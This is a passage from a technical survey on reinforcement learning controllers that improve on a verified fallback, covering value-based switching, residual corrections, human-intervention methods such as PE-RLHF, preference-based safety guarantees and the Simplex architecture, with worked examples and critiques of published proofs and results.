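Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, learns these values from trials. The learner runs its own policy up to a random step, then a randomly chosen baseline finishes the episode, providing data on that baseline's value. The learner then runs whole episodes and shifts its policy towards actions with a high advantage over the estimated $f$. The theorem is about the best policy found over many rounds, so the policy in any one round may be worse than every baseline.

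In tests on four simulated control tasks, with partly trained networks as baselines, MAMBA outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that imitates only the best baseline. Adding strictly weaker baselines could improve it further, but the benefit was smaller in the more complex tasks, where the same number of trials had to provide data on more value functions. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that MAMBA needs many samples and is not robust when all the baselines are poor. It proposes a larger set of reference policies, so that the learner can keep improving even then.

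### What errors in the values cost

In practice, the controller compares estimates $\hat Q$. Suppose each one is within $\varepsilon$ of the fallback's true action value. Whenever the controller takes the learned action,

$$Q_b(s,g(s))\ \ge\ \hat Q(s,g(s))-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat Q(s,b(s))-\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q_b(s,b(s))-2\varepsilon.$$

The learned action can therefore have an advantage as low as $-2\varepsilon$. If this happens at every step, the performance-difference identity gives a total loss of

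$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 200 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$.

A loss this large can occur in a system with a single state. Suppose the fallback's action gives a reward of 2 per step and the learned action gives 0. The fallback's return is 200, and taking the learned action for one step lowers the return by 2, so the true action values are 200 and 198. If the estimate for the fallback's action is 1 too low and the estimate for the learned action is 1 too high, both are 199. If ties go to the learned action, the controller takes it at every step and its return is 0.

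The engineer can prevent the loss with a margin $m$, so that the controller takes the learned action only if $\hat Q(s,g(s))\ge\hat Q(s,b(s))+m$. The advantage of every accepted action is then at least $m-2\varepsilon$, and the largest possible loss is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ 2\varepsilon-m)}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $m\ge2\varepsilon$ the loss is zero.

The margin also makes the controller reject some real improvements. With $m=2\varepsilon$, the controller is certain to accept a learned action only if its true advantage is at least $4\varepsilon$. In the car example, the advantages that matter are about 0.1, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.025 or less. Reaching that takes about 390 million tries of each action in each state, under the count-based bound given at the start with 1,000 states and 5 accelerations.

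Only the error in the difference between the two estimates matters. If both are 1 too high because they misjudge the traffic further on, the comparison is still correct. An engineer who can show that the estimated difference is within $e$ of the truth needs a margin of only $e$. In a simulator, the engineer can estimate this difference with paired runs of the fallback, where the learned policy chooses the first action in one run of each pair.

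As in a release test, this comparison should use data separate from the training data, because the learned policy tends to choose actions whose values $\hat Q$ overestimates.

### Values that belong to another policy

Exact values give no guarantee if they belong to the wrong policy. Suppose state 1 is driving behind a lorry and state 2 is driving in a fast lane with short gaps. In state 1, the fallback stays put and earns 0.5 per step. The learned policy changes lanes, which earns nothing at that step and puts the car in state 2 for good. Skilled driving in state 2 earns 1 per step, but both the fallback and the learned policy drive badly there and earn 0. A third policy, an expert, changes lanes and then drives well. At $\gamma=0.99$, the action values in state 1 are:

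| Whose values | Stay | Change lanes | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback's | 50 | 0 | Stay |
| The expert's | 98.5 | 99 | Change lanes |

With the expert's values, the controller changes lanes and then earns nothing, because neither of its available policies can drive in state 2. It loses 50 units although every value is correct.

The expert in this example is also the optimal policy. Standard Q-learning estimates the optimal policy's action values, so an engineer who takes the values from an ordinary trained network can run into the same problem.

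### Confidence-aware driving

Researchers at Tsinghua University have developed this kind of switching for cars. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a learned policy takes over from a rule-based planner when the rules seem to work poorly in the situation and confidence in the learned policy is high.

They calculated confidence from the recorded training data with the Lindeberg–Lévy central limit theorem. By this theorem, the average of $n$ independent returns has a roughly normal error, with a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. For example, suppose individual returns have a standard deviation of 10, and in some situation the planner averages 80 over 400 runs and the learned policy averages 82 over 25 runs. The confidence that the learned policy is better is then about 83%. If the learned policy had the same average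 over 100 runs, the confidence would be 96%. Like the t-test, this calculation is overconfident if crashes are rare and none has happened in the sample.

In a simulation of a two-lane roundabout, the combined controller did better than either the rules or the learned policy alone. Huang and colleagues describe a 2022 method from Cao's group that switches based on estimated driving risk instead of confidence.

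Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, measured confidence with ten neural networks that each estimate action values. The networks start from different random weights, and each recorded step has an 80% chance of entering a given network's training data. They should therefore disagree where data are scarce. The proposed action is the one that the most networks rate above the planner's, and it takes over if:

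1. its average estimated value is at least as high as that of the planner's action;
2. the share of networks that prefer it is above a threshold;
3. training has used both actions a minimum number of times in similar states.

The training target for each network is $r+\gamma\hat Q(s',b(s'))$, which assumes that the planner chooses the next action. Zhou and colleagues chose this target to make training more stable, but it also makes the networks estimate the fallback's values, as the proof requires.

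The method was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on a left turn across traffic at a T-junction without lights. The planner generates seven candidate paths, removes any that would lead to a collision if other vehicles behave as a simple model predicts, and picks the best of the rest. If none are left, it brakes. Over 300,000 training steps, the combined controller's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%, measured over 1,000 attempts at a time. It did better than the planner at every stage of training. The learned policy alone was worse than the planner until about 120,000 steps.

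This is good evidence that switching protects against a half-trained policy. However, the conditions include no margin based on a proven error bound, so the guarantee depends on how well the networks' disagreement reflects their errors. On a scale where a successful turn is worth 1, the standard deviation of their estimates was 0.13 (variance 0.017) in a situation that never occurred in training and 0.07 (variance 0.005) in one that training had used 431 times. The networks nearly agreed about a situation that none of them had seen, which makes the third condition important. But that condition counts training updates, so a single recorded example can satisfy it if training reuses the example often enough.

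Choosing the most popular action also makes the vote more likely to wrongly favour the learned policy. If ten networks voted at random, a given action would get at least seven votes 17% of the time. With seven alternatives to the planner's action and independent votes, at least one alternative would get seven or more votes about 73% of the time.

A controller with a higher success rate could also collide more often, because both the reward and the success rate treat a collision the same as getting stuck (stopping for about five seconds). If all the planner's failures were cases of getting stuck, the combined controller could have collided in up to 5.2% of attempts and still had the higher success rate.

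In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) aimed for a controller that never gets worse with more training. They report that it matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*, vehicles at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics used the technology, and the team still planned to verify it at large scale on open roads. Tests with an experimental vehicle can show that the switching works on real hardware, but can't cover enough distance to compare rates of serious crashes.

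Later work from the same group tests whole policies instead of choosing between actions. *DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) updates the learned planner of an autonomous bus after safety drivers have had to take over. The updated planner replaces the current one only if it passes tests on both ordinary driving and the takeover cases. The method performed 48.6% better than direct retraining, but this figure doesn't measure improvement over the planner already in the bus.

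### Adding a correction to the fallback's action

A residual policy has the form $\pi(s)=b(s)+f(s)$, where $b$ is the fallback and $f$ is the learned correction. *Residual Policy Learning* (2018), by Silver and colleagues, treats the fallback as part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train $f$. When the learner outputs zero, the policy does what the fallback does.

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), by Johannink and colleagues, used the same idea on a real robot. *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on training robot hands, reports that Johannink's group learned corrections to a conventional feedback controller for assembly tasks, and that Silver's group improved hand-designed and model-predictive controllers on long manipulation tasks.

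Training usually starts with the last layer of the correction network set to zero, so the controller begins close to the fallback. But the first updates rely on poor value estimates and may push the correction in any direction. An engineer can reduce this risk by training the value estimates first while holding the correction near zero.

*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the two designs. Its main method uses estimated values to choose between a learned action and the action of a policy that imitates demonstrations. A residual policy built on the same imitation policy did well against the other methods tested, but not as well as the main method, possibly because a residual policy has to cancel the base action to do something quite different.

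### Limiting the size of the correction

An obvious precaution is to require $|f(s)|\le c$. If the fallback's action value changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the action, the correction's advantage lies between $-Lc$ and $Lc$, so

$$-\frac{Lc}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ J(\pi)-J(b)\ \le\ \frac{Lc}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the car example, suppose $L$ is 0.5 units of return per m/s² and the correction limit $c$ is 0.2 m/s². The advantage is then at worst −0.1 per step, which allows a loss of up to 10 units. Reducing $c$ to 0.02 m/s² limits the loss to 1 unit, but it also limits the gain to 1 unit.

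Close to a crash, $L$ can be extremely large. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 41 m from an obstacle. Its fallback brakes at a constant 5 m/s², which stops the car after 40 m. If a correction weakens the braking by 0.2 m/s² throughout, the car hits the obstacle at 2.5 m/s.

The engineer can rule out such corrections by combining the two designs. The controller treats $b(s)+f(s)$ as the learned action and applies the correction only if this action's estimated value exceeds the fallback's by the required margin. Limiting the size of the correction makes this comparison easier, because the data have to cover only actions close to the fallback's.

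### Preserving the fallback's stability

Even a small correction can stop a controller from reaching its target. Let $x$ be the distance from the target, and suppose that under the fallback it changes as

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the correction. Without a correction, the distance shrinks by 10% per step. Now suppose the network learns $q=0.2x$, with a limit of 0.2 on its size. The distance grows by 10% per step until it reaches 1, and then keeps growing towards 2. The system ends up permanently away from its target, although the correction has never exceeded its limit.

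One remedy is to make the limit proportional to the distance, for example with

$$q=\kappa\,|x|\tanh(h(x)),$$

where $h$ is the network's output. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the distance after each step is at most $0.9+\kappa$ times the distance before it. With $\kappa=0.05$, the distance shrinks by at least 5% per step whatever the network has learned. For a system with several state variables, the engineer can replace $|x|$ with a Lyapunov function, which is a measure of distance from the target that decreases at every step under the fallback. The correction must then be small enough for the function to keep decreasing.

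This form limits how much the correction can offset a steady disturbance. Under the fallback alone, a constant push of 0.1 per step holds the system 1 unit from its target. The best correction with $\kappa=0.05$ reduces this distance to about 0.67 units.

Another approach computes the correction $q_t$ from past disturbances. A model predicts the next state as $0.9x_t+q_t$, and the disturbance is the actual next state minus this prediction. The correction does not affect the disturbance, because the prediction already accounts for the correction. A network that uses only past disturbances therefore creates no new feedback loop. The system still returns to its target as long as the network's output fades whenever the disturbances fade.

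Control engineers call the linear version of this the Youla parameterisation. With an exact linear model, it can represent every linear controller that stabilises the system, so it doesn't exclude any good ones.

An inexact model restores the feedback loop. If the true factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the prediction error also contains $0.05x$. A correction equal to 1.5 times the latest prediction error would then make the system unstable, although it would be stable if the model were exact. The engineer therefore has to limit how strongly the network responds, based on how wrong the model could be.

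Stability also doesn't ensure a good return. With the exact model, a correction of twice the last disturbance is stable. But after a single gust pushes the system 1 unit off target, the distance rises to 2.9 units before it starts to shrink, while under the fallback it would never have exceeded 1. So a stable correction still has to pass a comparison of values or a test before release.

### Recent residual methods for robots

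Much recent work in robotics adds corrections to a learned base policy rather than to a formula or a physics model. Usually no theorem shows that such a policy is stable, so the forms above have no stability guarantee to preserve.

In *SPARR* (2026), a robot first learns a base assembly policy in a physics simulator and then learns a correction on real hardware. The correction network receives real-world observations and the base policy's action. Half of its training data come from a set of successful runs and half from new trials. A new run joins the successful set if it completes the task in fewer steps than the set's median. This rule makes the robot faster, but it could favour quick insertions that strain the parts unless the test for success accounts for the force used.

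*Res-HIL* describes several other methods that keep a base policy and learn corrections to it, such as Policy Decorator, which limits the size of the correction and introduces exploration gradually. Most of these methods find useful corrections by trial and error, whereas *Res-HIL* learns them from what a person does when stepping in where the base policy fails.

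## When the training signal comes from people

When a person takes over from a learning controller, the learner gets an example of a better action in a state where its own action was poor, and the engineer doesn't have to write a reward function. But people get tired and distracted, and a policy that learns from their mistakes may end up worse than the fallback. Huang and colleagues designed PE-RLHF (physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback) to prevent this in cars. Their fallback is a physics model that combines the car-following formula with the MOBIL lane-change rule. PE-RLHF is meant to guarantee performance at least as good as this fallback's, even if the human feedback deteriorates.

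### How PE-RLHF works

During training, a person watches a simulated car and takes over when its driving looks wrong. Each step goes as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting.
2. If the person does not take over, the car executes the proposal.
3. If the person takes over, a set of neural networks estimates the value of the person's action and of the physics model's action. The car executes the person's action if its average estimate is higher by at least a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Otherwise it executes the physics model's action.
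4. The learned policy trains on the result.

We call the rule in step 3 the hybrid teacher. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the car approaches a roadblock, and the person takes over and steers left. This action has a higher estimated value than the physics model's action, so the car changes lanes. The person then steers too far, and the car nears the edge of the road. The physics model's action now has the higher estimate, so the car executes that instead.

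The value networks train on data from a warm-up phase, in which by default a skilled person drives for 10,000 steps. Each network starts from different random weights but uses the same data. The training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the expert driver's next action, so this part of the method does need a reward.

The learned policy trains without one. It uses proxy values, which have no fixed relation to return. At each takeover, training raises the proxy value of the action that the hybrid teacher chose and lowers that of the action that the policy had proposed. An update without a reward term then passes these values back to earlier states:

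$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\big].$$

Huang and colleagues prove that this update converges to a unique solution. That solution assigns every action a value of zero, because those values satisfy the equation. Anything the policy learns about good driving must therefore come from the takeovers, which the proof leaves out.

The method also penalises the policy for provoking takeovers. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the teacher's, where each action is a vector of steering and throttle. It is zero when the two actions point in the same direction, even if their sizes differ. For example, if the teacher brakes fully in a straight line and the policy had proposed a tenth of that braking, the penalty is zero, and the policy can learn to brake harder only from the proxy values.

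If the person doesn't take over, the method treats the policy's action as acceptable. A person who looks away while the car drifts towards a kerb therefore gives the same signal as one who is watching and approves.

### What the theorem proves

Let $g$ be the hybrid teacher, $h$ the person and $b$ the physics model. The theorem states that

$$J(g)=\max\{J(h),J(b)\}\ \ge\ J(b).$$

The equality is wrong because a hybrid of two policies can be better than both. In the earlier motorway example, the two planners each earned 70 over the whole trip, but a controller that used each one where it was better earned 100.

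The proof in the appendix works backwards from the last decision. With one decision left, the hybrid teacher takes the action with the higher reward. With $k+1$ decisions left, it takes the action with the higher sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, where the future value is its own:

$$V_g^{k+1}(s)=\max_{a\in\{h(s),\,b(s)\}}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V_g^k(s')]\big\}.$$

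Huang and colleagues assume that $V_g^k=\max\{V_h^k,V_b^k\}$ in every state and deduce that $V_g^{k+1}\ge\max\{V_h^{k+1},V_b^{k+1}\}$. The proof can't continue, because the next step needs equality and they have shown only an inequality. Assuming only the inequality at each step easily repairs the proof. The hybrid teacher is then at least as good as both the person and the physics model, the same guarantee as in the previous section for controllers that use their own true values.

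The assumption about values is a bigger problem. The proof needs the hybrid teacher's own exact values, but the networks estimate what would happen if the skilled driver from the warm-up phase continued. In the previous section's example, a controller lost 50 units because it relied on the correct values of an expert who was not going to drive. A tired mentor could cause the same kind of loss. Suppose the mentor tries to overtake when a fresh driver could do so safely. The networks give this action a high value because their data come from a fresh driver, so the car pulls out. The tired mentor then misjudges the gap, and by then neither the mentor nor the physics model may have a safe action left.

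The estimates for the physics model's actions are also weak. A person drives throughout the default warm-up, so the data contain those actions only where the person drove the same way. Adding more networks doesn't supply the missing examples. Zhou and colleagues' driving method at least counted how many networks scored an action higher and how often it had appeared in training, but PE-RLHF compares only the networks' average estimates.

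The threshold gives some protection against estimation errors. Under the value-error bound in the previous section, a threshold of 0.5 would rule out any loss if the networks estimated the physics model's own action values to within 0.25. The simulator's reward includes one unit per metre of progress along the lane, so if the value networks use the same reward, each estimate would have to be accurate to the equivalent of 25 centimetres of driving.

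### The learned policy drives alone

Even a perfect hybrid teacher would not give the learned policy a guarantee, because the teacher acts only during takeovers and is not used after training. If the mentor misses a danger during training, the physics model can't intervene either.

The learned policy will also reach different states without the teacher. Huang and colleagues credit Xue, Peng and colleagues, who studied imperfect teachers in 2023, with the point that this mismatch can harm training. They then bound its effect. Let $\pi$ be the learned policy, $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ the mixture of human and learned driving during training, and $T(s)$ equal to 1 if the person takes over in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. With rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the bound is

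$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{mix}})|\ \le\ \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}\big[T(s)\,\|h(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_1\big].$$

The last factor is the summed absolute difference between the person's and the policy's action probabilities, which is 2 if they never choose the same action. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in training, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000.

Suppose rewards are at most 1, so no return exceeds 100. If the person takes over in 26% of steps and always disagrees completely with the policy, the bound allows a difference of 5,200 units. It guarantees a difference of at most 1 unit only if such takeovers happen in at most one step out of 20,000. This condition is even harder to meet with continuous actions, because two deterministic drivers who steer at 10.0° and 10.1° count as disagreeing completely.

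Fewer takeovers would make this bound smaller, but the bound compares the learned policy with the training mixture, not with the human driver. A second theorem limits the difference between the mixture and the human driver. Its error term also contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and grows as takeovers become rarer, because the learned policy then does more of the driving in the mixture. An engineer therefore can't make both errors small just by changing how often the human driver takes over.

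A direct test would be more useful than either bound. The engineer could freeze the learned policy, run it without a mentor, and compare it with the physics model on scenes held out from training.

### Results against the physics model

Huang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They trained on 50 scenes and tested on 50 others, with random traffic and obstacles such as broken-down vehicles and traffic cones. PE-RLHF trained for 30,000 steps in about an hour, and the person provided the data for 26% of those steps. The professional mentors had at least 20 hours' experience in the simulator, and the amateurs had less than one.

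| Controller in the test scenes | Return | Success rate | Safety violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 388 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Physics model | 206 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| PE-RLHF, professional mentor | 391 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| PE-RLHF, amateur mentor | 376 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| PE-RLHF, lane-change rule only | 368 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| PE-RLHF, car-following formula only | 349 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
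| PE-RLHF, no physics model | 303 | 0.73 | 1.48 |

In the first comparison, which uses three runs of each, the policy learned by PE-RLHF finishes far more trips than the physics model. The differences in return and success rate are about eight and six times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

However, this physics model is an easy baseline to beat. Its rules mainly cover interactions between vehicles, so it often gets stuck behind cones and roadblocks. Huang and colleagues also made its settings slightly more cautious than usual, with the same 10 m standstill distance as in the earlier car-following example. An engineer could probably improve it a good deal by adding a rule for driving around stationary obstacles.

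The return rewards progress, speed and reaching the destination. It does not include collisions, so even a valid theorem about it would guarantee nothing about the number of violations. The simulator records collisions in a separate cost, adding 1 for every time step in which the car is in a collision. This cost depends on both the number of collisions and how long each one lasts, so a long scrape along a kerb can count for more than a brief, violent impact.

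For violations, the gap between 0.47 and 0.49 is less than half its standard error. The physics model's figure had a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, so a true difference of 0.02 would need about 65 runs of each controller to reach two standard errors. Huang and colleagues nonetheless write on their project page that the 0.47 result "significantly outperforms" the physics model.

The learned policy had more violations than the full physics model when it had an amateur mentor or only half of the physics model. Huang and colleagues write that every version in the comparison of physics models had fewer, but their table contradicts this. They report running their sensitivity experiments only once, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But the result with a professional mentor, which comes from three runs, doesn't show an improvement in safety either.

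The learned policy also travelled further, which gave it more opportunity to collide. Dividing violations by average distance gives 0.27 per 100 metres with a professional mentor, 0.44 with an amateur and 0.45 for the physics model. Adjusting for distance favours PE-RLHF more, but the reported distances are hard to reconcile with the returns. An average trip of 177 metres yields 177 units for progress and 20 for arriving, and at the reported speed, the speed reward adds at most about 27 over 1,000 steps. The total is at most about 224 units, but the reported return is 391. The table averages the maximum values at the last checkpoint, which might explain part of the gap.

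The ablation results, again from single runs, are the clearest evidence against a general guarantee. Without the penalty for provoking takeovers, the policy's return was 157, with 3.67 violations per episode. Without the cosine form of the penalty, its return was 172, with 2.93 violations per episode. Both returns are below the physics model's 206. The penalty doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem would apply equally to these versions. If it guaranteed the learned policy's performance, neither return could have fallen below the physics model's.

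Tests on real roads remain future work for Huang and colleagues.

### What the physics model adds to human intervention

The physics model still seems to help when people make mistakes. PE-RLHF builds on HACO, a 2022 method by Li, Peng and Zhou in which the car executes the person's action after every takeover. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods over 30,000 training steps. With professional mentors, PE-RLHF had 16.6 safety violations in training and HACO had 36.6. With amateurs, PE-RLHF had 35.2 and HACO had 165.5. We would expect this larger difference for amateurs if the physics model were replacing some of their bad actions.

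The share of takeovers in which the car used the person's action fits this explanation. It stayed at around 60–70% for professionals throughout training, but for amateurs it fell from a similar level to almost zero by about 25,000 steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that the amateurs became tired or inconsistent. By then, the amateurs were mostly deciding *when* the physics model should act, and the car rarely used their steering.

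This also limits what an amateur can teach. When the physics model gets stuck at a roadblock, the person has to provide a better action, and the value networks have to score it higher. A higher threshold filters out more mistakes but also rejects more useful corrections. In the sensitivity tests, raising the threshold narrowed the gap between professional and amateur mentors, because the physics model supplied more of the actions.

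Timely intervention also mattered. When people took over less often, the learned policy's return dropped to 248 and its violations rose to 2.41 per episode. An engineer can't reduce the mentor's workload just by asking for fewer takeovers, because the policy has to become good enough not to need them.

### Learning from one correction in several states

A correction usually teaches the policy about the state in which the person took over, but the policy may make the same mistake a moment later. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use each correction in several predicted states. Their method has four steps:

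1. Predict the car's path over the next $H$ steps, assuming that it keeps repeating the proposed action.
2. Show this path to the person, who takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road.
3. Record that the person's action $a^+$ is better than the proposed action $a^-$, both in the current state and in the first $L$ predicted states.
4. Train the policy to imitate the person's actions and to prefer $a^+$ to $a^-$ in all the recorded states.

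The preference part of the training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a^+\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a^-\mid s)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. At $\beta=1$ it equals $-\log$ of $\pi(a^+\mid s)$ divided by $\pi(a^+\mid s)+\pi(a^-\mid s)$. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.2 and its own a probability of 0.6, the fraction is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If training reverses the probabilities, the loss drops to 0.29.

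Suppose the car is drifting to the right and the person steers gently left. Half a second later on the predicted path, gentle steering may still be better than continuing to drift. Two seconds later, the car may be at the kerb, where only hard steering or braking would help. If $L$ were long enough to include that state, the method would still record gentle steering as the preferred action there. A short $L$ avoids these wrong labels but leaves out dangerous states that the policy could reach.

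Cai and colleagues bound the gap between the learned policy and the human driver using three quantities: the difference between the states in the preference data and those the learned policy visits, the error in the preference labels, and the error left after training. Increasing $L$ can reduce the difference in states but tends to increase the label error.

In tests on MetaDrive and on Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms, the method learned faster than an earlier intervention method and needed fewer demonstrations. The displayed path may also help people notice mistakes in time to intervene, which would make a lack of intervention better evidence that they approve. But the theorem compares the policy with the person, so if the person drives worse than the fallback physics model, a policy could match the person perfectly and still perform worse than the fallback.

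### A guarantee from preferences alone

People can also provide feedback by comparing two recorded runs and choosing the better one. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) uses such choices to guarantee improvement over an initial policy. Its algorithm, POSTPI, optimises a policy and applies a safety test to it. The engineer chooses the initial policy and a failure probability $\delta$. The probability that POSTPI returns a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward is at most $\delta$, even though the algorithm never observes that reward.

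POSTPI's guarantee is the one Thomas and colleagues gave for logged rewards in 2015, except that it uses preferences instead of rewards. It is also close to what PE-RLHF needs. An engineer could use the physics model as the initial policy, and the guarantee would apply to the policy POSTPI returns, which drives alone. The hybrid-teacher theorem has no failure probability because it assumes exact values, whereas POSTPI's guarantee allows for errors from limited data.

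Tse and colleagues prove the guarantee and test it in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks with safety constraints. They found that POSTPI reliably met the guarantee, while conventional methods for learning from preferences had an unacceptably high probability of returning poor policies. Such experiments can check the guarantee because the true reward is known in simulation. With real people, nobody can observe the true reward, so the guarantee depends on how people's choices relate to it.

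### How choices relate to returns

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If two runs have returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, a person prefers the first with probability

$$P(1\succ2)=\sigma(G_1-G_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}.$$

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The engineer fits a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

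These choices contain very little information about how bad a disaster is. A person would choose the worse run about once in 22,000 comparisons at a difference of 10, and effectively never at a difference of 1,000. A few thousand comparisons between a crash and a normal run can't distinguish these two cases.

The distinction can decide whether a new policy is better than its baseline. Suppose the new policy does better by 1 unit in 99% of runs and crashes in the rest. If a crash is 10 units worse than the baseline, the average gain is 0.89. If it is 1,000 units worse, the average loss is about 9. A valid test based only on these comparisons would have to allow for the larger loss and keep the baseline. To narrow the range of possible losses, the engineer could ask people to compare a series of intermediate outcomes, such as a near miss with a light scrape and a light scrape with a harder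 impact.

A wrong model of how people choose can make a policy look better than the baseline when it is worse. Suppose a tired person chooses at random in 20% of comparisons and follows Bradley–Terry in the others. The person then prefers a normal run to a crash only 90% of the time, however bad the crash is. A standard Bradley–Terry fit to these comparisons would estimate that a crash is 2.2 units worse than a normal run, since $\sigma(2.2)\approx0.9$. It would also estimate a true gain of 1 unit as 0.78. With these estimates, the new policy would appear better than the baseline as long as it crashed in fewer than about 26% of runs. If a crash is really 1,000 units worse, the new policy is already worse than the baseline when it crashes in one run out of 1,000. Collecting more choices from the same person would only make the engineer more certain of the wrong estimates.

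Most existing methods assume a known relation between choices and returns, which Zhang and Ying call "arguably restrictive" in *Sign-SZPO*. Their algorithm learns without knowing that relation. Agnihotri and Jain (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, allow for a rater of limited competence and biased recorded preferences. They combine the recorded choices with new trials and maintain a probability distribution over possible rewards and dynamics. Their guarantee limits the final policy's expected shortfall from the best policy, averaged over the systems that their prior beliefs allow. If the best policy returns 100 and the fallback returns 98, a shortfall of 5 would leave the new policy 3 units below the fallback, so an engineer would need to compare the new policy with the fallback separately.

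### Testing against a learned cost

A test on unused data can still fail if people's judgements enter it only through a learned model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies such a test to language models. The method trains a reward model on people's choices of the more helpful response and a cost model on their choices of the more harmful one, both with Bradley–Terry. It then follows the same split-and-test procedure as a release test on logged rewards, with prompts in place of episodes. The candidate maximises the learned reward, and it passes if an upper confidence bound on its average learned cost is no higher than a threshold.

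Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns an unsafe model with probability at most $\delta$, if the assumptions of the t-test hold. "Unsafe" here means that the *learned* cost model's average output is above the threshold, so the test prompts can't reveal a kind of harm that the cost model misses.

The threshold also needs care because, under Bradley–Terry, only differences in cost affect people's choices. If two responses have costs of 1 and 3, the model predicts that people will call the second more harmful 88% of the time. It predicts the same for costs of −4 and −2. With a threshold of 0, though, both responses in the first pair would fail the test and both in the second would pass. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, adds training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so the comparisons alone don't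 determine what a cost of zero means.

Comparing the candidate with a baseline avoids this problem. A constant added to the cost of every response cancels when the engineer subtracts the baseline's average cost from the candidate's. For a replacement controller, testing the difference between the two policies is therefore safer than testing the candidate against a fixed threshold.

Optimisation makes errors in a learned reward model more harmful, for the same reason that it favours overestimated action values. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls this "error-regret mismatch". A reward model can be very accurate on average over its training data but wrong about unusual behaviour, and a policy that maximises the learned reward may move towards that behaviour.

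*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses Atari games to test a method that learns a distribution over reward functions from preferences, then calculates a lower bound on a policy's performance at 95% confidence. In several games, the bounds ranked ordinary policies correctly. But in one game, a policy that did nothing and scored no points had a very high estimated mean performance and a very high lower bound. A release test based on that bound could have passed a useless controller. An engineer can look for such errors by adding bad policies to the test, such as one that never moves and one that crashes immediately, and checking that they fail.

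### Asking about safety separately

If people give only one overall preference, they may choose a fast run with a near miss over a slow, safe one, and the engineer can't tell how much weight they gave the near miss. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses separate feedback about safety. In one experiment, people judged recordings of driving in a highway simulator, giving one type of feedback at a time so that one judgement would not immediately influence the other. Adding the safety feedback improved the learning of safe policies over using general preferences alone.

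Separate labels would also suit the MetaDrive problem, where the comparison came out differently for return and for collisions. An engineer could require the learned policy to match the physics model on both measures, so that greater speed could not compensate for extra collisions. Each requirement needs its own test and its own share of the failure probability.

The highway experiment had no true reward or cost, so people also judged the finished policies. They evaluated ten runs of each method across three training seeds. Even if this means ten runs per seed, 30 runs without a crash would only establish, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below about 10%.

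## Handing control back to the fallback during operation

A policy can pass every test before release and still encounter a situation that none of the tests covered. The engineer can prepare for this by keeping the fallback running in the car, along with a monitor that hands control to the fallback when the learned policy gets into danger.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It combines a complex controller that engineers have been unable to verify with a simple fallback that they have verified. A verified monitor selects which one acts. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the fallback's safety while gaining the complex controller's features.

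Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list without changing its items, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct no matter what errors the fast program contains.

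A control command is harder to check because the correct command may be unknown. The monitor therefore predicts the state the command would produce. If the fallback could still stabilise the system from that state, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

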